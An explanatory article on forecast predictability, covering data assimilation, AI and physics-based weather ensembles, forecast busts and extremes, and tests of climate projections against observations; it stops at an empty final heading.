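Suppose a short forecast gives a temperature of 12°C with an error variance of 4, so it is typically wrong by about 2 degrees. A thermometer reads 10°C with an error variance of 1. If the two errors are independent and neither source is biased, the best weighted average gives the thermometer four times as much weight as the forecast. Write x_f and P_f for the forecast and its error variance, and y and R for the measurement and its error variance. The analysis x_a and its error variance P_a are then

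$$x_a = x_f + K\,(y-x_f), \qquad K=\frac{P_f}{P_f+R}, \qquad P_a=\frac{P_f R}{P_f+R}.$$

Here K is 0.8, the analysis is 10.4°C and its error variance is 0.8. The analysis is more accurate than the thermometer alone, even though the forecast was less accurate than the thermometer. This calculation is the Kalman update, part of a method Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

The weights are only as accurate as the variances used to calculate them. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF compares each observation with the short forecast for the same time and place, and collects statistics on the differences for each instrument. If the errors are independent, the variance of those differences is P_f + R, or 5 in this example. Forecasters need further evidence to decide how much of that variance comes from the instrument.

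### Why chaos leaves an error floor

After the update, the model runs forward to the next observation, and chaos enlarges the error. If the error grows by a factor a, its variance grows by a². The Kalman update can also be written as 1/P_a = 1/P_f + 1/R. Once growth and correction balance, every analysis has the same error variance P, and

$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{1}{a^2P}+\frac{1}{R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P=R\left(1-\frac{1}{a^2}\right).$$

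If errors double between observations, the variance settles at 0.75R. In the temperature example it falls from 0.8 to 0.762 and then 0.753, and further measurements barely reduce it.

The floor exists because old measurements become less informative. If errors double between measurements, each measurement counts for only a quarter as much when the next is made, so the whole history is worth 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3 as much as a single new measurement. If errors do not grow, every measurement keeps its full weight, and the variance falls towards zero as measurements accumulate.

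More accurate instruments reduce the error in the analysis proportionally. If the error falls to a tenth, it must double about 3.3 times (log₂10) to grow back to its old size, so the prediction horizon lengthens by about 3.3 doubling times. Bednář and Kantz (2024), in *Analysis of model error in forecast errors*, caution that real starting errors may be too large to grow exponentially like this. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of midlatitude weather, the tenfold reduction lengthened the horizon by up to five days.

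### Billions of variables at once

With many variables, P becomes a matrix that holds the error variance of each variable and the relationship between the errors in every pair. These relationships let forecasters use a pressure reading to correct the estimated wind nearby. But a matrix for 3.6 billion variables would have about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill 100 million terabytes. Forecasting centres avoid it in two main ways.

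Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations over a period of several hours. In its basic form, it minimises

$$J(x_0)=(x_0-x_b)^{\mathsf T}B^{-1}(x_0-x_b)+\sum_k\big(y_k-H_k(x_k)\big)^{\mathsf T}R_k^{-1}\big(y_k-H_k(x_k)\big).$$

The first term penalises departures from the short forecast x_b, and the second from the observations y_k. H_k converts the model's state at time k into what the instruments would record, such as the radiation reaching a satellite. B and R_k describe the errors of the forecast and the instruments respectively, and forecasters approximate B with simplified rules. With one variable and one measurement, the minimum is the Kalman update. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation Cycle CY23r4* adds a term that keeps the starting state consistent with the slow motion of the real atmosphere.

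To minimise J, the computer runs the model forward, works backwards to find how each starting value affected the misfit, adjusts the starting state and repeats. According to Isaksen (2013), this takes as much computing power as the ten-day forecast itself. Vonich and Hakim searched for starting states in a similar way, but with hindsight.

The ensemble Kalman filter estimates P from the differences between the short forecasts in an ensemble. If forecasts with higher pressure at one place also tend to have stronger winds at another, a pressure reading at the first place will correct the wind at the second. ECMWF combines the two approaches by running 50 perturbed assimilations and an unperturbed one.

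### Concentrating on the errors that grow

An ensemble of 50 forecasts can represent at most 49 independent directions of error, out of billions. It can still work because a chaotic system amplifies errors in only some directions, and errors in the others shrink. Anna Trevisan, Francesco Uboldi and others used this to design a method called assimilation in the unstable subspace, which corrects the forecast only along directions where errors grow or persist.

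*Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020) reviews the later proofs. For linear systems with a perfect model and adequate observations, the error that remains after many Kalman updates lies entirely in those directions. Carrassi and colleagues also tested the idea in a nonlinear atmospheric model with 20 variables, where errors grew in three directions and neither grew nor shrank in a fourth. The analysis error dropped sharply once the ensemble had five members, which is the minimum needed to cover four directions because the members' deviations from their average span at most one fewer direction than there are members. Adding more members did not reduce the error further.

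Adding an ocean made the task harder. The combined model had 36 variables. Errors grew or held steady in six directions, and in ten more they shrank so slowly that they still mattered. Accuracy kept improving until the ensemble had about 15 members.

Model error weakens the method further because it keeps adding errors in every direction, including those where errors shrink on average but can grow rapidly for a time. In a ten-variable version of Lorenz 96, Carrassi and colleagues added random errors with a variance of 1 at every step. Along one direction where errors shrink slowly on average, the error variance averaged about 808 without correction by observations. Errors in uncorrected directions also affect the corrected ones, so the ensemble's spread is too small to reflect the actual uncertainty. Forecasters compensate by artificially widening it.

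### Removing and adding observations

The most direct way to measure an observation's value is to repeat a forecast without it. Gaps in the satellite record provide a rough version of this test. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the state of the atmosphere from 24 hours of observations, without using a short forecast. Their 2022 data had gaps of up to a month for microwave sounders, satellite instruments that provide temperature and humidity information. During the gaps, errors in most variables rose by only 5–10%, although the 500-millibar height became more erratic.

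Gupta and colleagues assume that forecast errors double about once a day. At that rate, a 10% larger starting error shortens the forecast range by log₂1.1 ≈ 0.14 days, or a little over three hours. The loss is probably small because other instruments provided much of the same information. A conventional system should lose even less during a short gap, since its short forecast retains information from earlier observations. But the gaps were accidental, and the comparison uses different dates. A controlled experiment would run the same forecasts with and without the sounders.

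On 10 June 2026, ECMWF began using a new kind of observation, data from the cloud radar on the EarthCARE satellite. ESA's *A first* describes a thunderstorm more than 18 km high that the model represented much more accurately after assimilating the radar data. This clearly improved the starting state, but it won't necessarily improve a forecast for next week, because individual clouds become unpredictable within hours.

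*GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) compared two networks that predict satellite images up to a few hours ahead. One received only earlier observations, and the other also received the large-scale weather from ERA5. The network without ERA5 blended separate clouds and added speckled noise. Adding ERA5 largely removed these faults, but both networks made cold, high clouds grow too large and last too long. This suggests that the remaining error comes from the networks themselves rather than from missing information about the starting state.

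### Forecasts straight from observations

Several AI systems, including Aardvark Weather and HealDA, now estimate the current state directly from observations, without conventional assimilation, though they are still trained on ERA5. The table gives the typical error in the 500-millibar height, converted to metres from figures that Gupta and colleagues collected. Gupta and colleagues paired HealDA with FourCastNet 3, an existing AI forecasting model.

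| System | At the start | After 1 day | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble average | 2.7 m | 4.8 m | 29 m |
| HealDA with FourCastNet 3, ensemble average | 4.8 m | 6.9 m | 33 m |
| Aardvark, single forecast | 6.3 m | 9.5 m | 46 m |
| FuXi Weather, single forecast | 8.2 m | 10 m | 40 m |
| XiChen, single forecast | 10 m | 15 m | 50 m |

The comparison is rough because the years and grids differ, Gupta and colleagues read the last three systems' scores off published graphs, and averaging an ensemble reduces its error. ECMWF's starting error also looks smaller than it is, because ERA5 comes from a closely related system. Even so, the AI analyses are clearly less accurate. Gupta and colleagues traced much of HealDA's error to large-scale patterns that it reproduced far better for its training years than for 2022. Twenty years of data contain only about 7,300 days, too few examples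 of the whole atmosphere to train a large network well.

Ensembles may help Aardvark too. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that averaging seven Aardvark-based analyses beat the original single analysis for every main variable, but averaging four did not. The paper also could not reproduce Aardvark's published scores at weather stations with the released version of the network.

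ECMWF went further with GraphDOP, which does not use ERA5 even for training. The network learns from past observations to predict future ones (*GraphDOP*, 2024). *An update on AI–DOP* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as the first skilful medium-range forecasts from observations alone.

A successor, AIFS-DOP, reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. Its errors in high-altitude wind were close to those of ERA5 at the same resolution. But it made hurricanes too weak and dry regions too humid, and lost some small-scale motion.

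ECMWF now runs two prototypes of this kind every day, with grid points about 100 km and 30 km apart. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that they process the latest 30 hours of observations one six-hour block at a time and can produce a forecast within minutes of the last observation. If errors double once a day, a 30-hour-old measurement is less than a fifth as useful as a new one, so leaving out older measurements should reduce accuracy only slightly for fast-changing weather. It may reduce accuracy more in the stratosphere, where conditions change slowly.

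### Starting error against model error

Gupta and colleagues argue that forecasters now need better starting states most of all, because AI has already reduced model error and further reductions are getting harder. They describe forecast error as

$$\lVert\delta x_t\rVert\approx\lVert\delta x_0\rVert\,e^{(\lambda+\delta\lambda)t},$$

where δx₀ is the starting error, λ the growth rate due to chaos and δλ the extra growth due to the model's faults. To separate the two, they kept the model fixed and changed the starting state. They ran FourCastNet 3 from 128 dates in 2022, once from ERA5 and once from HealDA's analyses. The HealDA forecasts were 12 to 18 hours behind, but their errors grew at nearly the same rate. Two other AI models lost between 12 and 24 hours.

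HealDA's heights are off by 4.8 metres at the start, the same as ECMWF's after one day, which explains the loss of up to a day well. Better starting states would clearly improve these forecasts. But both sets of forecasts share the model's faults, so the experiment cannot show how much a better model would help.

To separate model error from error in the starting state, researchers keep the starting state fixed and change the model. Magnusson, Ackerley and colleagues built a dataset for such comparisons, with ten-day forecasts from seven models on 122 dates (*Skill of Medium-Range Forecast Models Using the Same Initial Conditions*, 2022). ECMWF's operational AI model, AIFS, allows another comparison because it still depends on 4D-Var for its starting states, just like the conventional model, as Boucher, Alexe and colleagues note. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model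 AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beat the conventional model for most variables and forecast lengths. Some of the conventional model's error must therefore come from the model itself, unless AIFS scored better only because its forecasts are smoother.

AIFS was trained to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts, and its advantage does not extend to every measure. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts with readings at weather stations and found that, before statistical correction, the conventional model did better in every region and up to 15 days ahead. After correction, AIFS did better in the tropics.

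The case for improving starting states first fails most clearly for slow tropical weather. The Madden–Julian oscillation is a region of heavy rain that travels eastward around the tropics over one to two months. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an AI model that forecasts the oscillation's storm activity skilfully for about eight days longer than ECMWF's conventional model. Zhang and colleagues expected a smaller gain for midlatitude forecasts from making the starting state ten times more accurate. Faults in the conventional model, rather than chaos, must have limited how far ahead it could forecast this kind of weather.

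Whether chaos or model error appears to be the main problem also depends on what forecasters measure. *Role of the metric in forecast error growth* (Orrell, 2002) contrasted results from two measures. Errors in the 500-millibar height could double in a day and a half or less, which suggests that chaos was the main problem. But when researchers measured errors in total energy, model error contributed most.

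The two errors are also not independent, because the analysis includes a short forecast made with the same faulty model. In the one-variable cycle, suppose that errors double between observations and the model adds error with a variance of 1 each time. With a measurement variance of 1, the forecast variance just before each observation settles at 4.2, compared with 3 for a perfect model. If the instruments become ten times more accurate, the measurement variance falls to 0.01. The forecast variance then falls a hundredfold, to 0.03, with a perfect model, but only to 1.04, about a quarter of its former value, with the faulty one. Even perfect instruments could not bring the faulty model's forecast variance below 1.

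## Forecasting how reliable a forecast will be

Detailed forecasts of midlatitude weather last about ten days on average, but some fail much sooner and others last longer. The speed of error growth depends on the state of the atmosphere, so some weather patterns are easier to forecast from than others, as Ferranti explains in *Flow-dependent verification of the ECMWF ensemble over the Euro-Atlantic sector*. Forecasters try to predict how large the error will be by running an ensemble and using its spread as an estimate.

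### Where errors grow and where they shrink

In Lorenz's three equations, a very small error δ changes according to

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=J\,\delta,\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}-10&10&0\\ 28-Z&-1&-X\\ Y&X&-8/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

J contains X, Y and Z, so error growth depends on the state. The attractor has two wings, one around each steady circulation, and trajectories that cross between them can pass close to the state of rest, X = Y = Z = 0. There, an error in the fastest-growing direction grows at a rate of 11.8, thirteen times the long-term average of 0.906, and becomes ten times larger in 0.2 time units. Near the top of a wide turn, where Y passes through zero and Z is about 38, small errors in every direction briefly shrink.

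A small cloud of starting points on one wing can stay together or split. The states that flow into the state of rest form a surface, which separates trajectories that will circle the same wing again from those that will cross to the other. A cloud entirely on one side of this surface stays compact for at least another turn, but one that straddles it splits. The average of the split cloud then lies between the wings, where few of its points are. Storm forecasts can split too. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) shows ECMWF's ensemble for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025 separating into distinct clusters of positions, which an average position cannot represent.

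To measure growth over a fixed time τ, let M be the matrix that turns a small starting error into the error τ later. The local growth rate is

$$\lambda_\tau=\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{\lVert M\delta(0)\rVert}{\lVert\delta(0)\rVert}.$$

The starting error that grows most is the leading singular vector. It is the eigenvector of MᵀM with the largest eigenvalue, σ², and it grows by a factor of σ. Take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&3\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

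Applying this matrix repeatedly eventually shrinks every error, because its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. But a starting error in the direction (0.28, 0.96) grows 3.2-fold in the first step. A forecast can therefore fail quickly even where the long-term growth rate of errors is low.

ECMWF and the US weather service both began issuing ensemble forecasts in December 1992. Computing time limited ECMWF to a few dozen forecasts per ensemble, so it altered the starting state along singular vectors, the disturbances that grow fastest over the first day or two. In 2010 it added disturbances from its perturbed data assimilations.

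### Scoring a forecast of probabilities

A probability forecast is reliable, or calibrated, if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For an ensemble, this means that the real weather behaves like one more member. Suppose the members and the real outcome all vary around the same average with variance σ². The mean of N members misses that average by a variance of σ²/N, so the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

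$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac1N\right).$$

In a 50-member ensemble, the typical error should exceed the spread by only 1%, and the outcome should lie above every member about once in 51 forecasts.

Reliability is not enough. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly reliable but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards both reliability and precision. For members xᵢ and an outcome y, it is

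$$\text{CRPS}=\frac1N\sum_i|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j| .$$

The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome, and the second lowers the score as the members spread apart. Lower scores are better. Suppose the temperature reaches 21°C. A three-member forecast of 18, 20 and 22°C scores 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. An overconfident forecast of 20°C from all three members scores 1, and a vague one of 10, 20 and 30°C scores 7 − 4.44 = 2.56. If the temperature had been exactly 20°C, the overconfident forecast would have scored 0 and the first one 0.44. Over many days, a forecaster gets the lowest average score by giving the true probabilities.

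### AI ensembles against ECMWF's

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a possible future state of the weather. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, makes small random changes inside four separately trained networks, and its developers trained it to minimise the CRPS. ECMWF trained the ensemble version of AIFS, operational since 2025, on a similar score.

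*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the operational versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead. It also tests a corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble, with the average and spread adjusted to fit the errors of 2018 and 2019. A temperature counts as a record if it is higher than any in ERA5 for the same place, month and time of day in 1979–2017.

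| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS after 3 days | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in score for whether a record occurs, after 3 days | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, after 3 days | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |
| Share of records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

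ECMWF's spread was only 65–70% of its typical error at short range, rising to 88% after five days. The AI ensembles were much closer to reliable. Wessel and colleagues also grouped forecasts by their spread, which is the most important test for deciding which forecasts to trust. The AI ensembles' errors matched their spread on both easy and difficult days, except that GenCast's larger spreads were slightly too small.

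The comparison somewhat favours AI. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that scoring a model with the measure it was trained to minimise gives it an advantage. That applies to WeatherNext 2 but not to GenCast, which was not trained on the CRPS and still beat ECMWF's ensemble. The choice of reference data matters more. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analyses, which contained 795,818 records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the two AI models lost much of their advantage for records, and ECMWF's ensemble was better at some forecast times. But measured against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, and WeatherNext 2 scored 10–19% better on whether a record would occur. The AI models' advantage therefore seems real, but smaller than the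 table suggests.

The results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, and GenCast did so for 78%. However, both AI models underestimated the strongest winds and had too little spread in wind speed, while ECMWF's ensemble had too much. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite the TCBench benchmark, in which the US physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the AI ensembles tested.

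### Forecast busts

Forecasters call a sudden, severe failure a bust. *Characteristics of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell, 2012) applies the term to six-day forecasts of the 500-millibar height over Europe with a typical error above 60 metres and a correlation with the observed pattern below 40%. ECMWF's forecasts had about 70 busts a year in 1990 and about 5 in 2011.

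Five busts a year are too few to study, so Rodwell's team used past forecasts from a single fixed version of the model and found 584 busts between 1989 and mid-2010. On average, these forecasts began with a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains and warm, moist, unstable air to its east. Such air feeds large clusters of thunderstorms, which slow the trough as it moves east. Errors in the simulated storms can travel across the Atlantic and grow on the way. Six days later, the forecast often missed an area of high pressure over northern Europe.

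The team then looked for the same starting pattern in later forecasts, from November 2010 to March 2012. It occurred 84 times, and errors over western Europe in those forecasts were about 30% larger than usual. Rodwell compares this pattern to the region between the wings of Lorenz's attractor. The ensemble's spread also increased, which gave some warning, but there was too little data to tell whether it increased enough.

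The Rockies pattern mostly occurs in spring, so autumn forecast busts probably have another cause. *Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability* (2026) cites an earlier finding that European busts peak in September and October. One suspected cause is tropical cyclones that curve towards the midlatitudes and disturb the flow there.

### Events beyond the training record

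Neural networks may fail on events stronger than any in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by removing from the training data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. They trained the AI model FourCastNet five times on the remaining data and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, starting each forecast from 51 slightly different states.

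For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 forecasts from the networks trained on restricted data had the storm weaken at first and kept its pressure above 980 hectopascals. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data had the pressure drop below 970, the threshold for Category 5. Across the 20 storms, no forecast from the restricted networks realistically reached the observed intensity. Yet these networks did as well as the others on ordinary weather and weaker storms, so neither their usual scores nor the spread of their forecasts indicated that they would fail on these storms.

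Networks did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data. The networks could still predict intense storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

AI ensembles may do well on heat records because temperatures that break a record in London are common in other places, so the network has trained on similar heat. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on records set in 2022. With ERA5 as the reference, their advantage over ECMWF's ensemble grew as heat records became more extreme, but shrank as wind records did. The heat advantage grew partly because ECMWF's ensemble predicted extreme heat records too often, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted records too rarely. The two studies used different reference data, which may explain some of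 this disagreement.

Earlier studies had found that AI models underestimate records, and by more when a record falls by a wider margin. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a limit on all models that learn from data. But the pattern alone does not show a fault, because even a perfect forecast of the average outcome produces it when researchers select days by their outcome. Suppose half the variance of temperature is predictable and half is not, both normally distributed. Among days that turn out 10°C above normal, a perfect forecast of the average will have predicted 5°C above normal on average, and among days 12°C above normal, 6°C. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring every day, including those when a predicted record did not occur. The experiment by Sun and colleagues is stronger evidence of a real limit,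 because its networks differed only in their training data.

### Acting only while the spread is small

A user could monitor an ensemble's spread to decide when to trust a model. Suppose the user can tolerate an error of Δ and acts only when the spread is below Δ/2. If errors are normally distributed and the spread matches them, the error will exceed Δ in at most 4.6% of the cases where the user acts. If the spread is only 70% of the true error, as in ECMWF's short-range temperature forecasts, that limit rises to 16%. A correction based on past errors can fix this mismatch as long as future errors resemble past ones.

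For ordinary weather, with thousands of past forecasts to test against, this seems a sound way to decide when to act. But the check fails when all members share an error. If every member is off by the same amount b, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

$$b^2+\sigma^2\left(1+\frac1N\right),$$

while the spread is still σ. More members do not reveal b. In July 2022, as a record-breaking day in London approached, ECMWF's ensemble concentrated on temperatures that were too low. Twelve hours ahead, every member was below the temperature that occurred. A user who trusted the small spread would have acted on the wrong forecast.

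Comparing different models is of limited help because they share much of their error. Garg and colleagues ran ten AI models from the same ERA5 starting states and found that about 60% of the error variance after five days was common to all of them. Some of this shared error comes from the starting states and from weather that no model could predict, rather than from faults the models have in common. With this much shared error, averaging ten models reduces the typical error by only 20%, compared with 68% if their errors were independent.

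Forecasts of rare events are hard to check because there are few events to check them against. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance on 100 independent occasions and it never happens, the true probability could still be nearly 3%. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 forecasts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent forecasts without a failure, or about eight years of daily forecasts. Many of the hundreds of thousands of heat records set in one year fell on the same days in neighbouring places, so they provide fewer independent tests than there are records.

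A forecasting system may change before enough cases accumulate to test it. ECMWF used four versions of its physics-based model during the three years of storms in Chalumeau and colleagues' first comparison, and the last version halved the grid spacing. Rerunning one fixed model over past dates, as Rodwell's team did, gives a longer test record, but it cannot show how the model will perform in conditions that have not occurred before.

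A separate alarm for unfamiliar conditions would be useful but hard to design. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the restricted networks' training data included pressures below 988 hectopascals in midlatitude storms, so an alarm based on pressure alone would not have flagged an intense tropical cyclone as new. And when a forecast started while the storm was still weak, the starting state resembled the training data and only the weather that followed was new.

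## Predicting responses to outside forcing

We can predict a year ahead that July will be warmer than January in the Northern Hemisphere, even though nobody can forecast the weather on 15 July that far ahead. Suppose a northern city averages 20°C in July and 0°C in January, and daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5°C around these averages. A forecast made a year ahead for a given July day will typically be off by 5°C. But a random January day will be warmer than a random July day only about 0.2% of the time, and the chance that January as a whole will be warmer than July is practically zero.

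The seasons are predictable because they follow the amount of sunlight, which the weather cannot change. Sunlight is a forcing, an influence from outside the system. Chaos makes the order of warm and cold days hard to predict, but the forcing largely determines their average temperature.

### Two questions about climate

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, defined climate as the statistics of the weather over a long but finite period. Predicting how those statistics will change from now on, for example whether next winter will be colder than normal, is still prediction of the first kind because the answer depends on the present state. A question of the second kind is how the statistics would differ with twice as much carbon dioxide. The answer is a forecast only if someone also predicts that carbon dioxide will double.

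Lorenz expected the climate to change in the next century even without extra carbon dioxide. He wrote that people would therefore want a forecast of the actual climate, but might have to settle for an estimate of the effect of the added carbon dioxide.

A simple energy budget shows why that estimate can be easier:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - kT .$$

Here T is the change in global temperature, F the forcing in watts per square metre, C the heat capacity of the climate system (mostly the upper ocean), and k the extra heat the planet loses to space per degree of warming. Under constant forcing, T approaches F/k from any starting point. An error in the starting temperature shrinks as e^(−kt/C) instead of growing, as it would in a chaotic system. The equation leaves out weather, so only observations can show whether the real climate behaves this way.

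### The cooling after Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and left a haze of fine particles in the stratosphere that blocked sunlight. In *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992) used a NASA climate model to predict that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. A report in *Science*, *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, put the predicted cooling at about half a degree.

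*A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Hansen, Sato et al., 1996) compared the forecast with measurements. The observed cooling reached 0.5°C in September to November 1992, but the model generally cooled somewhat too much. *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* (Parker, Wilson et al.) also found a cooling of up to 0.5°C, in mid-1992. *Global surface air temperature in 1995* (Hansen, Ruedy et al., 1996) reported that by 1995 the temperature had returned to about the level of 1990, the previous record year.

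The model's grid cells measured 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, or roughly 900 by 1,100 km at the equator. That is far too coarse for a useful weather forecast, but it was good enough for the global average.

The forecast was less accurate for winds and regional temperatures. In January to March of both 1992 and 1993, the world was about 0.4°C warmer than the model had predicted, with the extra warmth over Asia and North America. Parker and colleagues attribute this extra warmth to changes in atmospheric circulation that the model did not fully reproduce. The model also predicted too brief a warming of the stratosphere. The modelers had assumed that the particles would shrink within months, as measurements at one site had shown after the 1982 eruption of El Chichón, but Pinatubo's particles grew for about a year.

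Pinatubo is only a weak test of forecasts of greenhouse warming. When forcing lasts a short time, the planet has little time to lose or regain heat, so the energy budget reduces to

$$T \approx \frac{1}{C}\int F\,dt .$$

The constant k, which determines the eventual warming from carbon dioxide, has dropped out. Hansen, Sato and colleagues likewise write that the short-term response to volcanic particles depends only weakly on the climate's long-term sensitivity.

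### Fifty years of warming projections

Forcing that lasts for decades gives a better test. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global temperature published from 1970 onwards with observations from after each one's publication, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

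A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed per unit of forcing:

$$\text{implied warming for doubled CO}_2 = 3.7\ \text{W/m}^2 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F} .$$

They did the same for the real climate, using estimates of the actual human forcing. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

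The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA. Its middle scenario, B, warmed about 54% too much, but its forcing also grew 27% too fast. It therefore warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

The correction raised the count from ten to 14, but it did not improve the average skill score that Hausfather and colleagues gave the projections. That average was 0.69 with and without the correction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. Several models from the 1970s had been right partly by luck, because two errors partly cancelled. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them too sensitive, and they left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too small. The correction removed only the second error. The 17 projections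 are also not independent, since three of them are scenarios from the same 1988 model.

Scenario B agrees better with later data. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives an observed warming trend since 1984 of 0.23°C per decade, compared with 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15°C in scenarios A, B and C. Scenario B's trend is therefore about 26% too high, although this comparison starts four years earlier than the one by Hausfather and colleagues.

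Newer climate models have not always matched observed warming better than older ones. In December 2025, Hausfather compared three generations of models in The Climate Brink's *Comparing climate models with observations*. Models run around 2004 matched the warming since 1970 almost exactly, those from around 2011 warmed about 10% too fast, and the average of those from around 2020 warmed 23–25% too fast. Some of the newest models are much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than earlier ones, and excluding these brings the average close to the observations. Most of this period had passed when the models were run, so this is a weaker test than a true forecast.

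Even past forcing is uncertain. Pollution particles reflect sunlight and offset part of the greenhouse effect, but nobody has measured their total effect well. If they offset more, the net forcing was smaller, and the climate must be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it did. A model can therefore match past temperatures with errors in both forcing and sensitivity, and those errors will not cancel in future. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, argue for a larger offset and higher sensitivity, and hold that cooling by particles was still increasing between 1970 and 2005.

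### One model, many histories

The observed climate is a single run of the real system, and it mixes the response to forcing with variations that would have happened anyway. Modellers separate the two with a large ensemble. They run one model many times with the same forcing and almost the same starting state, and write the temperature in run i as

$$T_i(t) = R(t) + n_i(t),$$

where R is the response to forcing and n the internal variability. Chaos makes n different in every run, so averaging over the runs leaves R, and the spread around the average shows the size of n. Small starting differences ruin a weather forecast, but here they are what makes the method work.

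For *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (2015), Kay, Deser and colleagues simulated the climate from 1920 onward 30 times, with starting air temperatures that differed by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees, roughly the size of a computer's rounding error. All the runs warmed globally, but in the winters from 1979 to 2012, some cooled over large parts of North America or Eurasia where others warmed strongly.

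A short calculation shows why region and period matter so much. If yearly temperatures scatter independently around a trend with standard deviation σ, the trend measured over N years has a random error of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{N^3}}$$

per year. Take σ = 0.1°C for the whole globe and 1.5°C for winters in one region, and let forcing warm both by 0.3°C per decade.

| | Random error over 15 years | Random error over 50 years |
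|---|---|---|
| Globe | 0.06°C per decade | 0.01°C per decade |
| Winters in one region | 0.9°C per decade | 0.15°C per decade |

The region has a 37% chance of cooling over 15 years and a 2% chance over 50 years. Real variability is more persistent than this, because the ocean carries heat from one year to the next, so the true errors are larger.

This bears on a current dispute over recent warming. The world warmed by about 0.4°C per decade from 2011 to 2025, while The Climate Brink cites an estimate of 0.27°C per decade for the human contribution. The gap is about twice the random error in the table. But a strong La Niña cooled the globe at the start of the period, and an El Niño warmed it near the end. Hausfather thinks some of the extra warming is probably internal variability and that it is too early to say how much. *Heating Up to Expectations* (Perkins, 2026) reports that the climate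 scientist Michael Mann and colleagues found the record heat of 2024 to be in line with climate models.

If an observed trend lies outside nearly all the runs in a large ensemble, chance is a poor explanation for the mismatch, and something else is probably wrong. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews such comparisons. Models reproduce the long-term rise in global temperature and water vapour, and the growing frequency of marine heatwaves. They also reproduce the shift of the southern jet stream as the ozone layer thinned, and the pause in that shift as ozone began to recover.

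However, most runs predict that the temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific should have weakened, but it has strengthened. Models also miss the strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic since 1951, which has affected rainfall in Europe. These mismatches could come from a wrong response to forcing, but Simpson and colleagues also list as possible causes too little internal variability in the models, errors in the forcing, poor observations or a flawed method of comparison. A planet's energy budget limits its average temperature much more tightly than its wind patterns.

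### Where the starting state still helps

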